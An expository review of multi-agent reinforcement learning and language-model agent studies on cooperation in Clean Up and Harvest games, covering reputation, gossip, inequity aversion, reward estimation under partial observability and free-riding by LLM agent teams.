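### Turns or territories

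Five players can share the cleaning by each looking after one stretch of the river or by taking turns. Hughes and colleagues conclude that both people and agents took turns. To measure this, they listed the players in the order they entered the river to clean. Each turn scores 0.25 for every turn other players have taken since that player's last turn, up to a maximum of 1. A player who takes two turns in a row scores 0 for the second, two players who alternate score 0.25, and five players in strict rotation score 1.

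If five players enter in random order, the expected score is about 0.59. The human groups scored 0.62 when identifiable and 0.58 when anonymous, so their order was hardly more regular than chance. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, which shows a much clearer rotation. This comparison may understate how regular the human groups were, because the chance score is lower when some players rarely clean. With only four equally active cleaners, it is 0.51. Shuffling the actual turns within each episode would give a better benchmark.

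The turn-taking score also rises when more players help clean, even if they do so in no particular order. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that groups with higher scores earned more. In a statistical analysis, Hughes and colleagues attribute 29% of the effect of identifiability on returns to turn-taking for humans and 47% for agents. Some of this may reflect how many players helped.

There is better evidence that players did not divide up the river. The measure of territoriality is effectively 1 divided by the average number of players who visited each visited river cell. People scored 0.36 when identifiable and 0.42 when anonymous, or roughly 2.8 and 2.4 players per cell. The agents scored 0.42 and 0.58 in the same conditions. The lower scores in the identifiable condition don't necessarily mean that players cared less about territory, since players who spend more time at the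 river will cross paths more often.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn. When a cleaner leaves the river, waste builds up and apples soon grow more slowly, unless someone else goes to clean. In the human version, new waste appeared at about ten cells per second. A player in the orchard can therefore learn that when a cleaner returns, there will soon be fewer apples and it is time to go and clean. This cue works even with a small window, because the cleaner walks into the orchard where the others are eating, so they don't need to see the river.

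The cue also works without colors, since any lavender figure coming back from the river means the same thing. But it doesn't show which player in the orchard should go next. Colors and bars can help by showing who has done the least. This could explain why identifiable agents rotated more regularly than anonymous ones.

Learners are much less likely to discover territories by accident. An agent moves almost at random early in training and rarely stays in one stretch of the river. Five agents staying in five different stretches at once is rarer still, so they hardly ever experience the results of dividing the river this way. People don't start by moving at random, but they may not try territories either, because video games often reward exploring the whole map.

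This explanation came after the results and has not been tested. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) had already reported the same experiment. It attributed turn-taking, which the model had correctly predicted, to the reputation motive. The 2025 paper puts more weight on how easy turn-taking is to learn. Hiding players for a few seconds after they leave the river would test whether the others rely on seeing them return.

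### What the players already agree on

A player can gain a reputation for cleaning only if the others agree that cleaning is good. Hughes and colleagues built this agreement into the experiment. Tutorials taught the participants how pollution affects apples, and the bars measured only cleaning. The agents' penalties also counted only cleaning. Agents would have had the same incentive to keep up with one another at standing in a corner if the penalty formula had counted that instead.

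Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They point to other work in which agents learn what to approve of by watching what others punish. Such groups could do without a built-in norm, but they might settle on a norm that is pointless or harmful.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that no other existing model of cooperation in Clean Up predicts the effect of anonymity. For example, agents that dislike unequal rewards respond to how much others earn, regardless of who they are. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues doesn't explicitly depend on tracking identities, and neither does a method in which agents imitate how nice others are. Hughes and colleagues did not run these models in the anonymous condition, so their claim is a prediction.

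The same argument applies to their own formula, which uses only an agent's own cleaning and the group average, so a single bar showing that average would be enough to compute the penalty. In this model, anonymity causes harm by making the record of cleaning unreliable, which would also hinder an agent that imitates others' niceness if it relied on that record. The argument therefore works for the colors but not for the bars. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that future models without a reputation motive might fit the human data equally well.

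### One witness per game

Identity matters more directly when agents can choose whom to deal with. Leung, Turrini and colleagues studied this in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), using a population of 30 learners that play the Prisoner's Dilemma without a map. In each round, every agent picks a partner, who can't refuse, and the two play one game. Each agent remembers every other agent's last known action and uses this memory both to choose partners and to decide whether to cooperate.

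When agents knew only what others had done to them personally, cooperation failed, and in most games one player exploited the other. Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game. Mutual cooperation rose to over 90% of games after about 17,000 training episodes. Most agents had learned to play tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last known action even if it was toward someone else. A defector's next partner might therefore already know about the defection.

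Only one of the 28 agents that could watch each game does so, but agents accumulate memories over many rounds. Each agent plays about two games per round, so any given agent watches it about once every 14 rounds, in addition to the games they play with each other. In a population of 50, this interval grows to about 24 rounds, and mutual cooperation fell to about 85%. Adding a second observer to each game shortens the interval to about 12 rounds, and cooperation returned to above 90%.

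Agents also chose more partners when they had extra information, averaging 4.3 different partners per episode with an observer and 1.5 without one. Agents that knew little about the others mostly stayed with a familiar partner, which left them vulnerable when that partner started to defect.

These agents recognize everyone perfectly, and each is equally likely to be the observer. On a map, only nearby players see an action. In Clean Up, the players most likely to see someone cleaning are the other cleaners, while free riders in the orchard may not see it. Players also can't avoid a free rider by choosing another partner, because everyone eats from the same orchard.

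### Gossip among harvesters

Witnesses can also tell others what they saw. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, added this to Harvest, with ten independent learners that see five cells in every direction. Each agent holds an opinion between −1 and 1 of every other agent. An agent's opinion of another falls when it sees the other:

- eat one of the last two apples in the observer's view;
- stand where the observer sees no apples at all, whoever ate them;
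- fire the beam at an agent with a good reputation.

The opinion rises when the other stands next to one of the last two apples and leaves it alone.

Agents gossip at each step by averaging their opinions of one another with those of all agents within a certain distance. Wu and Silva compared no gossip, gossip within five cells and gossip across the whole map, with the same view radius each time. An agent sees another in yellow if its opinion of that agent is zero or higher, and in red if it is negative.

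Gossip spreads information but also dilutes it. Suppose one agent has seen an offense and holds an opinion of −0.9 of the offender, while the other eight have no opinion, which counts as 0. After one exchange across the whole map, all nine hold an opinion of −0.1. The witness now thinks better of the offender, but everyone sees the offender in red, so a single witness is enough to warn the whole group.

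Agents without reputations ate about 67 apples each early in training and about 50 later, as they learned to strip the map of apples. With reputations, they ate more than 110 at every gossip distance. Wider gossip raised the harvest and spread it more evenly over time. Gossip across the whole map produced the largest harvest but lower equality than the other versions. Wu and Silva suggest that everyone then aimed their beams at any agent with a bad reputation, which left it little chance to recover. Gossip within five cells kept most of the gain without this inequality.

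We can learn little about gossip from the large difference between having reputations and not having them, because every agent receives its own reputation as an extra reward, worth up to 1 per step, as much as an apple. The experiment therefore rewards agents directly for restraint. This reputation is the average opinion of the whole population, even when agents don't gossip. An agent in the version without gossip still loses reward for an offense that only one other agent saw, so its acts are less private than one would expect without gossip.

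The comparison between gossip distances is more informative, because only the sharing of opinions changes. Wider gossip helped agents choose targets for their beams. Firing at an agent with a good reputation carries a penalty, and reputation depends on everyone's opinions, but the color an agent sees on a target reflects only its own opinion. When all agents share their opinions, that color usually matches the target's reputation. With no gossip, an agent may fire at someone it saw misbehave and damage its own reputation, because most of the others didn't see the misbehavior and still think well of the target.

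How much gossip adds also depends on how much agents can see for themselves. In Wu and Silva's second test, which had no map, 15 agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma in randomly drawn groups of five. The agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds, and how far opinions spread made little difference, probably because each agent met four others in every round and soon had first-hand experience of most of the population. In Harvest, an agent may go a long time without seeing what happens at the other end of the map, so it has to rely more on what others report. All the agents in Wu and Silva's experiments report their opinions truthfully. If they could lie, an agent could make a rival look red to everyone else by reporting an offense that nobody else was there to see.

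## Caring about others whose situation is only partly visible

An agent in Harvest may see another agent eat the last apple in a patch, but it never sees the other agent's reward. It doesn't need to know that reward if it judges others only by their conduct. The reputation reward in Clean Up, for example, compared how much agents cleaned. But many researchers get learners to cooperate by giving them a social preference, a term in the agent's objective that depends on how well the others are doing. Most social preferences compare or add up rewards, so an agent has to know the others' rewards.

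### Inequity aversion

The best-known social preference in these games is inequity aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed as a model of human behavior. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learners in gridworlds. Agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its reward from the game, N is the number of agents and the sums run over the other agents. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead.

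Agents rarely eat at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals, written e, instead of single rewards. At each step, the program multiplies an agent's total by γλ and adds its new reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old rewards fade from the total.

In an example with two agents, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so totals shrink by about 11% per step. The weights are α = 5 and β = 0.05, which gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. Agent 1 eats an apple at step 1, and neither agent eats again.

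| Step | Agent 1's total | Agent 2's total | Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0 | −0.04 | −4.46 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.03 | −2.50 |
| All steps together | | | 0.54 | −45.9 |

Agent 1 still gains from eating, although the penalties cancel almost half of the apple's value. If β were above 0.11, the penalties would exceed the apple's value, and agent 1 would do better not to eat while agent 2 has nothing.

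Agent 2 has a strong reason to fine agent 1. In these games, a player can give up 1 to fine another player 50. If agent 2 minds only being behind, fining agent 1 at step 2 takes 1 from its own reward but reduces its penalties by about 41.

Hughes and colleagues tested the two aversions separately in groups of five. In Clean Up, the penalty for being ahead worked well. An agent that is ahead can close the gap by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. Two agents in these groups regularly cleaned a lot of waste. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked better, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others for overharvesting, although the group lost a large part of its reward to fines. The benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. Timing matters because the penalty reaches an overharvester within a few steps, long before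 the apples run out.

These agents received everyone's running totals at every step, so an agent in the orchard knew exactly how well a cleaner far outside its window was doing. Inequity aversion may have succeeded partly because of this extra information, which the window does not provide.

Other social preferences also require access to other agents' rewards. A benevolent agent adds the average of the others' rewards to its own. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gives agents a social value orientation, meaning that each agent aims for a certain ratio between its own rewards and those of the others.

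Kong and colleagues avoided the problem of estimating how well others are doing by having each agent estimate how useful others are to it. Their agents give away part of their own reward, and give more to agents whose actions seem to have helped them. To judge this, an agent uses its own view to predict what another agent sees, and works out what that agent might have done instead.

### Estimating others' rewards from one's own

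Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, kept the standard preferences but withheld the others' rewards. Each agent estimates them in three steps:

- It learns a model of its own reward, which predicts the reward from what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw next.
- It applies this model to what another agent saw and did, which gives the reward it would have received in that agent's place.
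- It adds these predictions up into running totals and puts them into the formula for its social preference.

An agent that has eaten apples can recognize when another agent eats one, because each agent's observations are arranged around that agent. Its estimate of the other agent's reward is correct only if the game rewards both agents for the same events.

An agent that settles into cleaning stops eating, so its recent experience soon contains no apples and it can also forget what a reward looks like. To prevent this, each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own steps with a nonzero reward and keeps training its model on them. The social preference stays off for the first 20,000 steps to give the model time to learn.

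An agent needs the other agents' observations and actions to apply its model to them, and the program supplies these during training. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. The agents share no parameters and exchange no messages.

### Two places for the estimate

The agents learn with PPO. If an action turns out better than the agent's critic predicted, PPO gives it a positive score and makes it more likely. Mohamed and colleagues tried feeding the estimates into this process at two points.

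An agent can add the social term to its reward. The critic then learns to predict the combined reward, so an agent that dislikes being ahead comes to expect a penalty when it is ahead and can learn to avoid getting ahead. But errors in the estimates affect both the critic and the policy.

Alternatively, the agent's reward and critic stay as they are, and the social term changes only the score that makes an action more or less likely. Agent i scores each step of agent j by asking whether it went better than i's own critic would have expected:

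δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ − Vᵢ(oⱼ) + γVᵢ(oⱼ′).

Here r̂ᵢⱼ is the estimated reward, and Vᵢ(oⱼ) and Vᵢ(oⱼ′) are the values that i's critic assigns to what j sees before and after the step.

Suppose agent 1 cleans the river while agent 2 waits in the orchard. An apple appears next to agent 2, and agent 1's critic raises its value estimate for agent 2's view from 4.0 to 4.5. Agent 2 hasn't eaten yet, so its reward is 0 and its score is 0 − 4.0 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 0.455. If agent 1's own score for this step is −0.2 and it weights both scores equally, the sum is 0.255, which is positive, so cleaning becomes more likely. The full method also includes scores from later steps and puts all scores on a common scale before combining them.

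Agent 1 gets this credit whether or not its cleaning made the apple grow. Apples that would have appeared anyway are equally common after every action, so over many episodes these coincidences average out, leaving only the effect of agent 1's actions on agent 2.

Benevolence worked well in the policy update, but inequity aversion did not. In the update, a comparison between agents only shifts weight from one score to another, and nothing in an agent's reward penalizes being ahead. With full view in Clean Up, inequity-averse groups collected 590 apples per episode when inequity aversion was applied in the policy update, and 1,353 when the estimates entered the reward together with a look-ahead term.

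### Counting what others are about to earn

A running total contains only past rewards. A cleaner has earned nothing lately, so it appears far behind even if apples are about to grow for it. An agent with a strong aversion to being ahead may respond by not eating. Inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards did this in Clean Up whenever the penalty for being ahead was strong, so Mohamed and colleagues chose a weak penalty for them.

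The look-ahead corrects for this by adding a share of the expected future:

xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + wγVᵢ(oⱼ′), with w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ).

The factor w puts the critic's value on the same scale as the running total. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, it is about 0.09. Suppose an eater in the orchard has a total of 2.3 and a cleaner has 0. If the critic values the cleaner's position at 25 and the eater's at 10, the cleaner's level becomes 2.3 and the eater's 3.2, so the gap shrinks from 2.3 to 0.9. If the critic valued both positions equally, the gap would stay the same. The look-ahead therefore helps only if the critic predicts more future reward for the cleaner than for the eater.

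With full view, the look-ahead roughly doubled the harvest of inequity-averse groups in Clean Up. It also helped in Escape Room, a game without a map, where three of five agents must each take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever before the others can leave and earn 10. If nobody ever gets out, no agent learns what getting out is worth, and the estimated rewards stay at zero. Without the look-ahead, benevolent agents whose reward included the estimate earned nothing there. In Clean Up, however, the look-ahead lowered the harvest of such benevolent agents by about 290 apples.

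### From the whole map to a 15 × 15 window

In their main experiments, Mohamed and colleagues let every agent see the whole map. They then cut the view to 15 × 15 cells. The Clean Up map is 25 × 18, so an agent in a random position sees about a third of it. Groups of five collected the following numbers of apples per episode, averaged over eight training runs:

| Agents in Clean Up | Full view | 15 × 15 window | 15 × 15 window and memory |
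|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | about 1,900 | 2,196 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | about 1,280 | 1,725 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 1,353 | 0 | about 400 |

The benevolent agents that used the policy update harvested as much with the small window as with full view. The inequity-averse agents had done slightly better than them with full view, but stopped harvesting with the small window.

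The columns are not directly comparable, because Mohamed and colleagues trained the agents with the small window for 7 million steps instead of 5 million and retuned their settings. These changes seem to have raised the scores, since the benevolent agents with true rewards did better with the small window than with full view. The experiment therefore can't show that a smaller window does not hurt benevolent agents' performance. But longer training can hardly explain a drop from 1,353 apples to zero.

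Tuning might explain the inequity-averse agents' poor results, since it relied on only two training runs per setting. Ordinary selfish agents with memory collected just three apples at the setting chosen this way, so tuning can pick a bad setting. Mohamed and colleagues looked at the estimates and the look-ahead separately to find out what had gone wrong for the inequity-averse agents.

### Why the look-ahead failed

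The estimated rewards did not cause this, since their correlation with the true rewards was between 0.98 and 0.99, as high as under full view. That accuracy is plausible because eating happens at the agent's own position, so even a small window shows it.

Two further tests pointed to the look-ahead. With the small window and no memory, inequity-averse groups in Clean Up collected:

| | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
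|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |

Adding the look-ahead cut the harvest to zero even when agents knew exactly what the others had earned. Inequity aversion itself can work with a small window, as the harvest of 573 apples shows. The agents in Hughes and colleagues' study also cooperated with a 15 × 15 window, true rewards and no look-ahead.

The look-ahead doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Even without it, agents that relied on estimates collected only 111 apples, compared with 573 for agents with true rewards. Part of this difference may come from tuning, because the agents that relied on estimates kept the weights chosen for use with the look-ahead, while the agents with true rewards had weights chosen for them.

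Mohamed and colleagues attribute the failure to the observations the critic receives. Under full view, another agent's observation shows the whole map, including the river and all the apples. With a small window, a cleaner's observation may show only water and waste. An agent that has spent most of its time in the orchard has little experience with such views, and they don't show how many apples are growing elsewhere. Its critic may then greatly underestimate the value of the cleaner's position, so the agent reacts to a gap between them that doesn't exist.

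This explanation fits the partial recovery of agents with memory, but nobody has tested it directly. One could test it by giving the critic the whole map during training while leaving the policy with the small window. If the explanation is right, inequity-averse agents should start harvesting again.

Considering others' future rewards can work with a small window when agents don't have to estimate those rewards. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents with 15 × 15 windows to care about both the size and the equality of everyone's future rewards. They used the rewards each agent went on to earn in the episode, so no critic had to estimate the other agent's future rewards from its window. In a hard version of Clean Up, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents ended up cleaning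 in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents. They also collected about twice as much as the inequity-averse agents. But this method needs the others' true rewards, which Mohamed and colleagues wanted to do without.

The policy update also applies an agent's critic to other agents' observations, but it kept working. It uses the change in value from one step to the next, and the program subtracts the average score before combining scores. If the critic undervalues every view of the river by a similar amount, most of that error probably cancels out. The look-ahead adds the value itself, so the error affects the comparison for as long as the cleaner stays at the river.

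Another reason benevolence may be more robust is that a constant error in estimating the others' average doesn't change which action looks best to a benevolent agent, but it can make an inequity-averse agent believe it is ahead when it is behind. The agents that coped with the small window differed from those that failed both in their preference and in where they used the estimate, so the results don't show which difference mattered more.

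### Who ended up with nothing

The group with the largest harvest in Clean Up also divided it most unequally. With true rewards, the poorest benevolent agent ate nothing, both under full view and with the small window. Under full view, the two poorest agents in these groups did 96% of the cleaning. Benevolence permits this because it counts only the average, so a benevolent cleaner values one agent eating four apples as much as four agents eating one each.

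Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update were somewhat more equal. Under full view, their poorest member ate 83 apples, although the two poorest still did most of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead were the only ones that really shared the work. Their poorest member ate about 252 apples, close to the group average of 271. The small window therefore badly harmed the fairest groups, while the less equal ones were largely unaffected.

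In Commons Harvest, seven agents share a 16 × 38 map, and a 15 × 15 window covers about a quarter of it on average. With this window, benevolent agents that used the policy update collected 646 apples without memory and 482 with memory, while selfish agents collected 187. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead did no better than selfish agents.

Under full view, the benevolent groups in this game, whose agents cared about the others' average, collected 416 apples, twice as many as the selfish groups. But their poorest member ate only 8 or 9, compared with 28 in the selfish groups. The inequality was even greater with true rewards, where one agent ate about 560 of 657 apples and the poorest ate less than one.

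Longer training favored agents that knew the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with memory and small windows in Commons Harvest for 14 million steps. Agents that used estimated rewards hardly improved after the first 7 million, while benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving. At one of the two settings used with true rewards, the group's poorest member did better than the poorest member of any group that used estimates.

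### When others value things differently

An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own may misjudge them if their rewards differ. To test this, Mohamed and colleagues gave all five agents in Clean Up a full view and made an apple worth 2 to two of them and 1 to the rest. Groups that used estimates still divided the rewards more evenly than groups that had the same preference but used true rewards. With inequity aversion, for example, the poorest agent earned 224 with estimates and 117 with true rewards.

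This test can't show whether misjudging others' values does harm, because even agents that knew the true rewards didn't adjust the shares. Apples were worth more to two of the agents, but those two ate about as many as everyone else and ended up with twice the reward.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found that even true rewards can mislead when agents differ. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Suppose every agent eats one apple every ten steps. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the running totals of reward average 0.46 for the low earners and 1.38 for the high earners. At the study's weight of α = 3, each low earner loses about 1.5 per step for being behind, 30 times its average reward per step from apples. In the experiment, the inequity-averse low earners stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples.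 Low earners with a social value orientation fired their beams mainly at the high earners, which narrowed the gap.

To prevent this, Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's running total to its own range, so that 0 is the lowest value it has reached and 1 the highest. Agents that behave alike then have similar rescaled totals, even if one earns three times as much. They also varied the strength of the social preference by agent type, making it stronger for types with more influence.

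### Hearing about rewards from neighbors

Demir and colleagues' third change directly concerns partial observability. Agents no longer receive everyone's running total at every step. Instead, an agent learns the current total of each agent in its view, and each agent in view also passes on what it last knew about the others, along with the time of each report. If agent A meets agent B, and B saw agent C 20 steps ago, A has a 20-step-old figure for C. When several agents in view have information about C, A takes the most recent.

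As printed, the rule replaces A's own figure for C even if A saw C more recently than any of its neighbors did, though the program may handle this case differently. In Harvest, the average age of the reports fell to a low value during training, so information seems to have spread quickly among the ten agents.

Demir and colleagues conclude that this local feedback matches the performance of full access to everyone's rewards. The agents with all three changes cooperated better in Harvest than ordinary inequity-averse agents with full access, and there was less conflict between the two types. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local information. According to the appendix of *Fairness over Equality*, the new weights made inequity aversion four to six times as strong in Harvest, on top of the rescaling. These changes could have hidden a loss from having less information. A fair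 test would give agents the same rescaling and weights but full access to everyone's totals.

The other game in the study, Coins, can't settle the question. Two agents collect coins of two colors, and taking a coin of the other agent's color hurts that agent. Each agent's 11 × 11 window covers the entire grid, so it always sees the other agent and always has current information.

The two studies limit information in opposite ways. In Demir and colleagues' study, agents learn actual rewards, but only from agents in view and the reports those agents pass on. Mohamed and colleagues give each agent everyone's observations during training, however far away the others are, but never their actual rewards. Five 15 × 15 windows placed at random would together cover about 84% of the Clean Up map, compared with 34% for one.

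Neither study tested agents with both limits. Such agents would have to estimate rewards from their own window, and only for the agents they can see. In Clean Up, an agent in the orchard would compare itself mostly with others who are eating, and might never notice how much less reward the cleaners receive.

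## Language-model agents that see only their own rewards

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues told teams of language-model agents that apples need a clean river to grow, but showed each agent only how many apples it had eaten. Over repeated trials, most teams left the cleaning to fewer and fewer agents. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents who see only their own apples may overlook how much they depend on the cleaners. But an agent that understands this may also prefer to let others clean.

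### The river as text

Guo and colleagues tested three closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) and five open ones (Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B). Each team consisted of five copies of the same model and played three episodes of five trials, with up to 400 steps per trial. The map and the hidden rules changed between episodes but stayed the same across the trials within an episode, so agents could use what they had learned in earlier trials.

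In OpenCleanup, their version of Clean Up, the hidden rules determine what each tool does, and the agents must discover them. Waste has one of five hues and is dark, mid or light. Agents have to lighten dark waste twice before they can clear it. They make a tool by picking up two base tools in order, and only 7 of the 16 possible pairs do anything. One pair lightens dark waste, another lightens mid waste, and the other five each clear light waste of one hue.

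At every step, each agent receives a text description of what it sees. Its view is the standard 11 × 11 window from Melting Pot 2.0, which lies mostly ahead of the agent. The window is printed as a grid of two-character codes with row and column numbers, where AP is an apple, @B is agent B and G2 is dark green waste. Above the map are the tool effects the agent has discovered, its own notes, where it last saw each of the others, and its recent steps. Below the map is a list of the actions it can take. The model replies with one action and at most one edit to its notes. After each trial, it condenses the notes into a short list for the next trial.

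Agents can't send messages and never see one another's scores, tools or notes. But they can tell one another apart and see what others' shots do to any waste in view. They may also see more than the size of their window suggests. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a GPT-6 Sol agent had seen each teammate for an average of 72% of the previous trial.

### Who did the cleaning

To measure how widely a team shares the work, Guo and colleagues use the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σ sᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cells the team cleared. It is 5 if all five agents clear equally many cells and 1 if a single agent clears them all. If two agents clear 40% each and a third clears 20%, it is 2.8. This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which took longer to master the tools.

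The effective number may fall because of free-riding or because the team is dividing the work sensibly. It may also leave out some of the workers. In one trial, the GPT-6 Sol agent saw one teammate lighten 4 dark cells, another lighten 11 mid cells, and a third clear 12 light cells. If only cleared cells count, as the definition suggests, the effective number for these three is 1. Counting all 27 changes equally gives 2.6.

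Guo and colleagues therefore also compared total cleaning in trials 2 and 5. They show these totals and the returns only as curves, but describe how they changed and give figures for early cleaning:

| Model | Cells the team cleared or lightened in the first 50 steps, trial 1 | Same, average of trials 2–5 | Total cleaning, trials 2 to 5 | Return in later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 37 | Slightly lower | Held or rose |
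| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 21 | Stayed high | Held or rose |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 21 | Slightly lower | Fell |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | 18 | Fell | Fell |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 16 | Fell | Fell |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 15 | Fell | Fell |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 10 | Fell | Fell |

Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, because the agents spent fewer steps testing tools. Returns then declined for several models. Four models cleaned less and earned less, which looks more like free-riding than a good division of labor. But with only three episodes per model, one unusual map can noticeably change an average.

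### How one agent came to rely on the others

The GPT-6 Sol agent in the printed example, agent B, never did much cleaning. In the first trial it fired eight times, cleared nothing and ate 10 apples. In the second it fired twice, again cleared nothing and ate 15. In its notes for the third trial, B compared these two harvests, listed which teammate dealt with which shade of waste, and concluded, "Let them clean while I harvest."

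In another note, B linked the first apples of trial 2 to about eight river cells that others had cleared. B planned to check the river if apples stopped growing, and they stopped in trial 3. At step 116, B saw no apples, and all four teammates were in the orchard with B. So far in that trial, B had seen the others clear only four cells. It set off for the river, carrying a tool that lightens dark waste.

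Other agents had more to gain from staying in the orchard. Another GPT-6 Sol agent went from 12 apples in its first trial to 44 in its second without clearing any waste. In a GPT-6 Luna team, one agent ate 39 apples without ever entering the river, while a teammate spent 114 steps in or beside it, cleared 49 cells and ate nothing.

### Misplaced credit or self-interest?

B's notes don't fit the explanation that agents overlook the cleaners' contribution. B recorded that it had done well while others cleaned, and it knew where to go when the apples ran out. Guo and colleagues had also told all the agents that apples grow only while the river is clean enough, that cleaning helps everyone, and that only the apples an agent eats itself count toward its score. An agent that follows these instructions has a reason to free-ride even if it fully recognizes the cleaners' contribution. However, the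 instructions didn't include how many apples a given amount of cleaning would produce, so the agents may have underestimated the effect of cleaning. The learners in the key-and-door game, by contrast, had to work out from rewards alone that their help mattered at all.

Guo and colleagues also provide some evidence about motives. To draw a Schelling diagram, they told some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. Both kinds saw the same things. An agent earned more as a defector among four cooperators than it would have by cooperating too, so the instructions evidently changed behavior. However, the group-minded agents were also told to spend time on work that helps everyone, which is a strong hint to clean.

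The same experiment suggests that self-interest isn't the whole explanation. A lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than each agent did when all five were defectors. The defectors were free to clean, and one of them could have raised its own score that way. Perhaps they underestimated the benefit, as Guo and colleagues propose, or each was waiting for another to start.

To separate misplaced credit from self-interest, an experiment has to include situations in which cleaning pays for the cleaner. Suppose that an agent can eat 10 apples in the time it takes to clean, and that it would later eat a fifth of the extra apples its cleaning produces. Three kinds of agents would then behave as follows:

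| Extra apples from cleaning | Cleaner's share | Selfish, knows the effect | Selfish, overlooks the effect | Cares about the group, knows the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | Harvests | Harvests | Cleans |
| 100 | 20 | Cleans | Harvests | Cleans |

The two selfish agents behave differently with 100 extra apples but identically with 20, so their free-riding at 20 doesn't show what they understand. The other four players should be scripted agents that never clean, because otherwise a selfish agent may be waiting for them to do it. The experimenters could then tell some agents how many apples the cleaning had produced. If this made selfish agents clean only when doing so increased their own reward, part of the problem would be that they credit the wrong actions for the apples.

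Showing agents each other's scores would be a different change, since it would also let them compare themselves. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a version of Clean Up that would suit such a test. Four language-model agents play without a map and see everyone's past choices. All who harvest in a round get equal shares, so a harvester knows what each of the others earned. Hiding past choices from some groups would show whether this knowledge matters.

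Results from other games suggest that more information can change agents' behavior without solving the problem. In a trading game in *CollabSim* (2026), language-model agents accepted more trades in most settings when a dashboard showed them information about their partners, but they didn't become richer. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of industry, armies and a shared biosphere. When agents could see their neighbors' holdings, more of the biosphere survived, but the agents also attacked one another more often.

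*Beyond Scalar Rewards* comes closer to testing the credit explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to play Clean Up and Gathering, then revised them after seeing the results. They did at least as well on every measure when shown efficiency, equality, sustainability and peacefulness alongside the reward as when shown the reward alone. The proposed reason is that too little cleaning and too much cleaning can produce the same reward, so a model that sees only the reward can't tell which way to adjust. But a model designing a strategy for a group has no apples of its own to protect, so the result doesn't show that this problem causes free-riding. It shows only that reward alone can be a poor guide to how much cleaning is needed.

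### Are the agents' notes evidence of causes?

Notes are better evidence here than a player's recollections would be, because the model rereads them before every decision. A note to let others clean could therefore cause an agent to stay in the orchard, or it could merely describe what the agent would have done anyway.

Agents don't always follow their notes. After its second trial, one GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to clear a belt of waste quickly and reach the orchard by the middle of the next trial, but it then cleared nothing. *CollabSim* describes a similar gap between what agents say and what they do in another game, where agents in larger groups gave more confident answers about their collaboration even as some groups of nine cooperated less.

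The set-up also influences what agents write. Guo and colleagues asked them to note what the others seemed to be doing and which ways of playing had worked well. The program's summary of each trial listed how many cells the agent had cleared and how many apples it had eaten, so an agent that compares its harvests in its notes may just be repeating the summary. Guo and colleagues also quote selected notes without counting how many agents wrote similar ones, so the quoted notes may not be typical.

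One could test a note's effect by replaying a trial from the same starting point with the note deleted, or replaced by one recommending an early trip to the river. This would take many replays, because language models' choices vary from run to run. If agents cleaned no more without the note, the note would not be the reason they cleaned so little.

### Saving apples for others to eat

Guo and colleagues also built OpenHarvest, a version of Commons Harvest in which an apple's color and ripeness determine its reward. Here agents do learn something about others' rewards, because each agent gets a list of the apples it saw others eat, and an apple gives the same reward whichever agent eats it. An agent that has tried a certain kind of apple therefore knows what reward another agent got for eating one.

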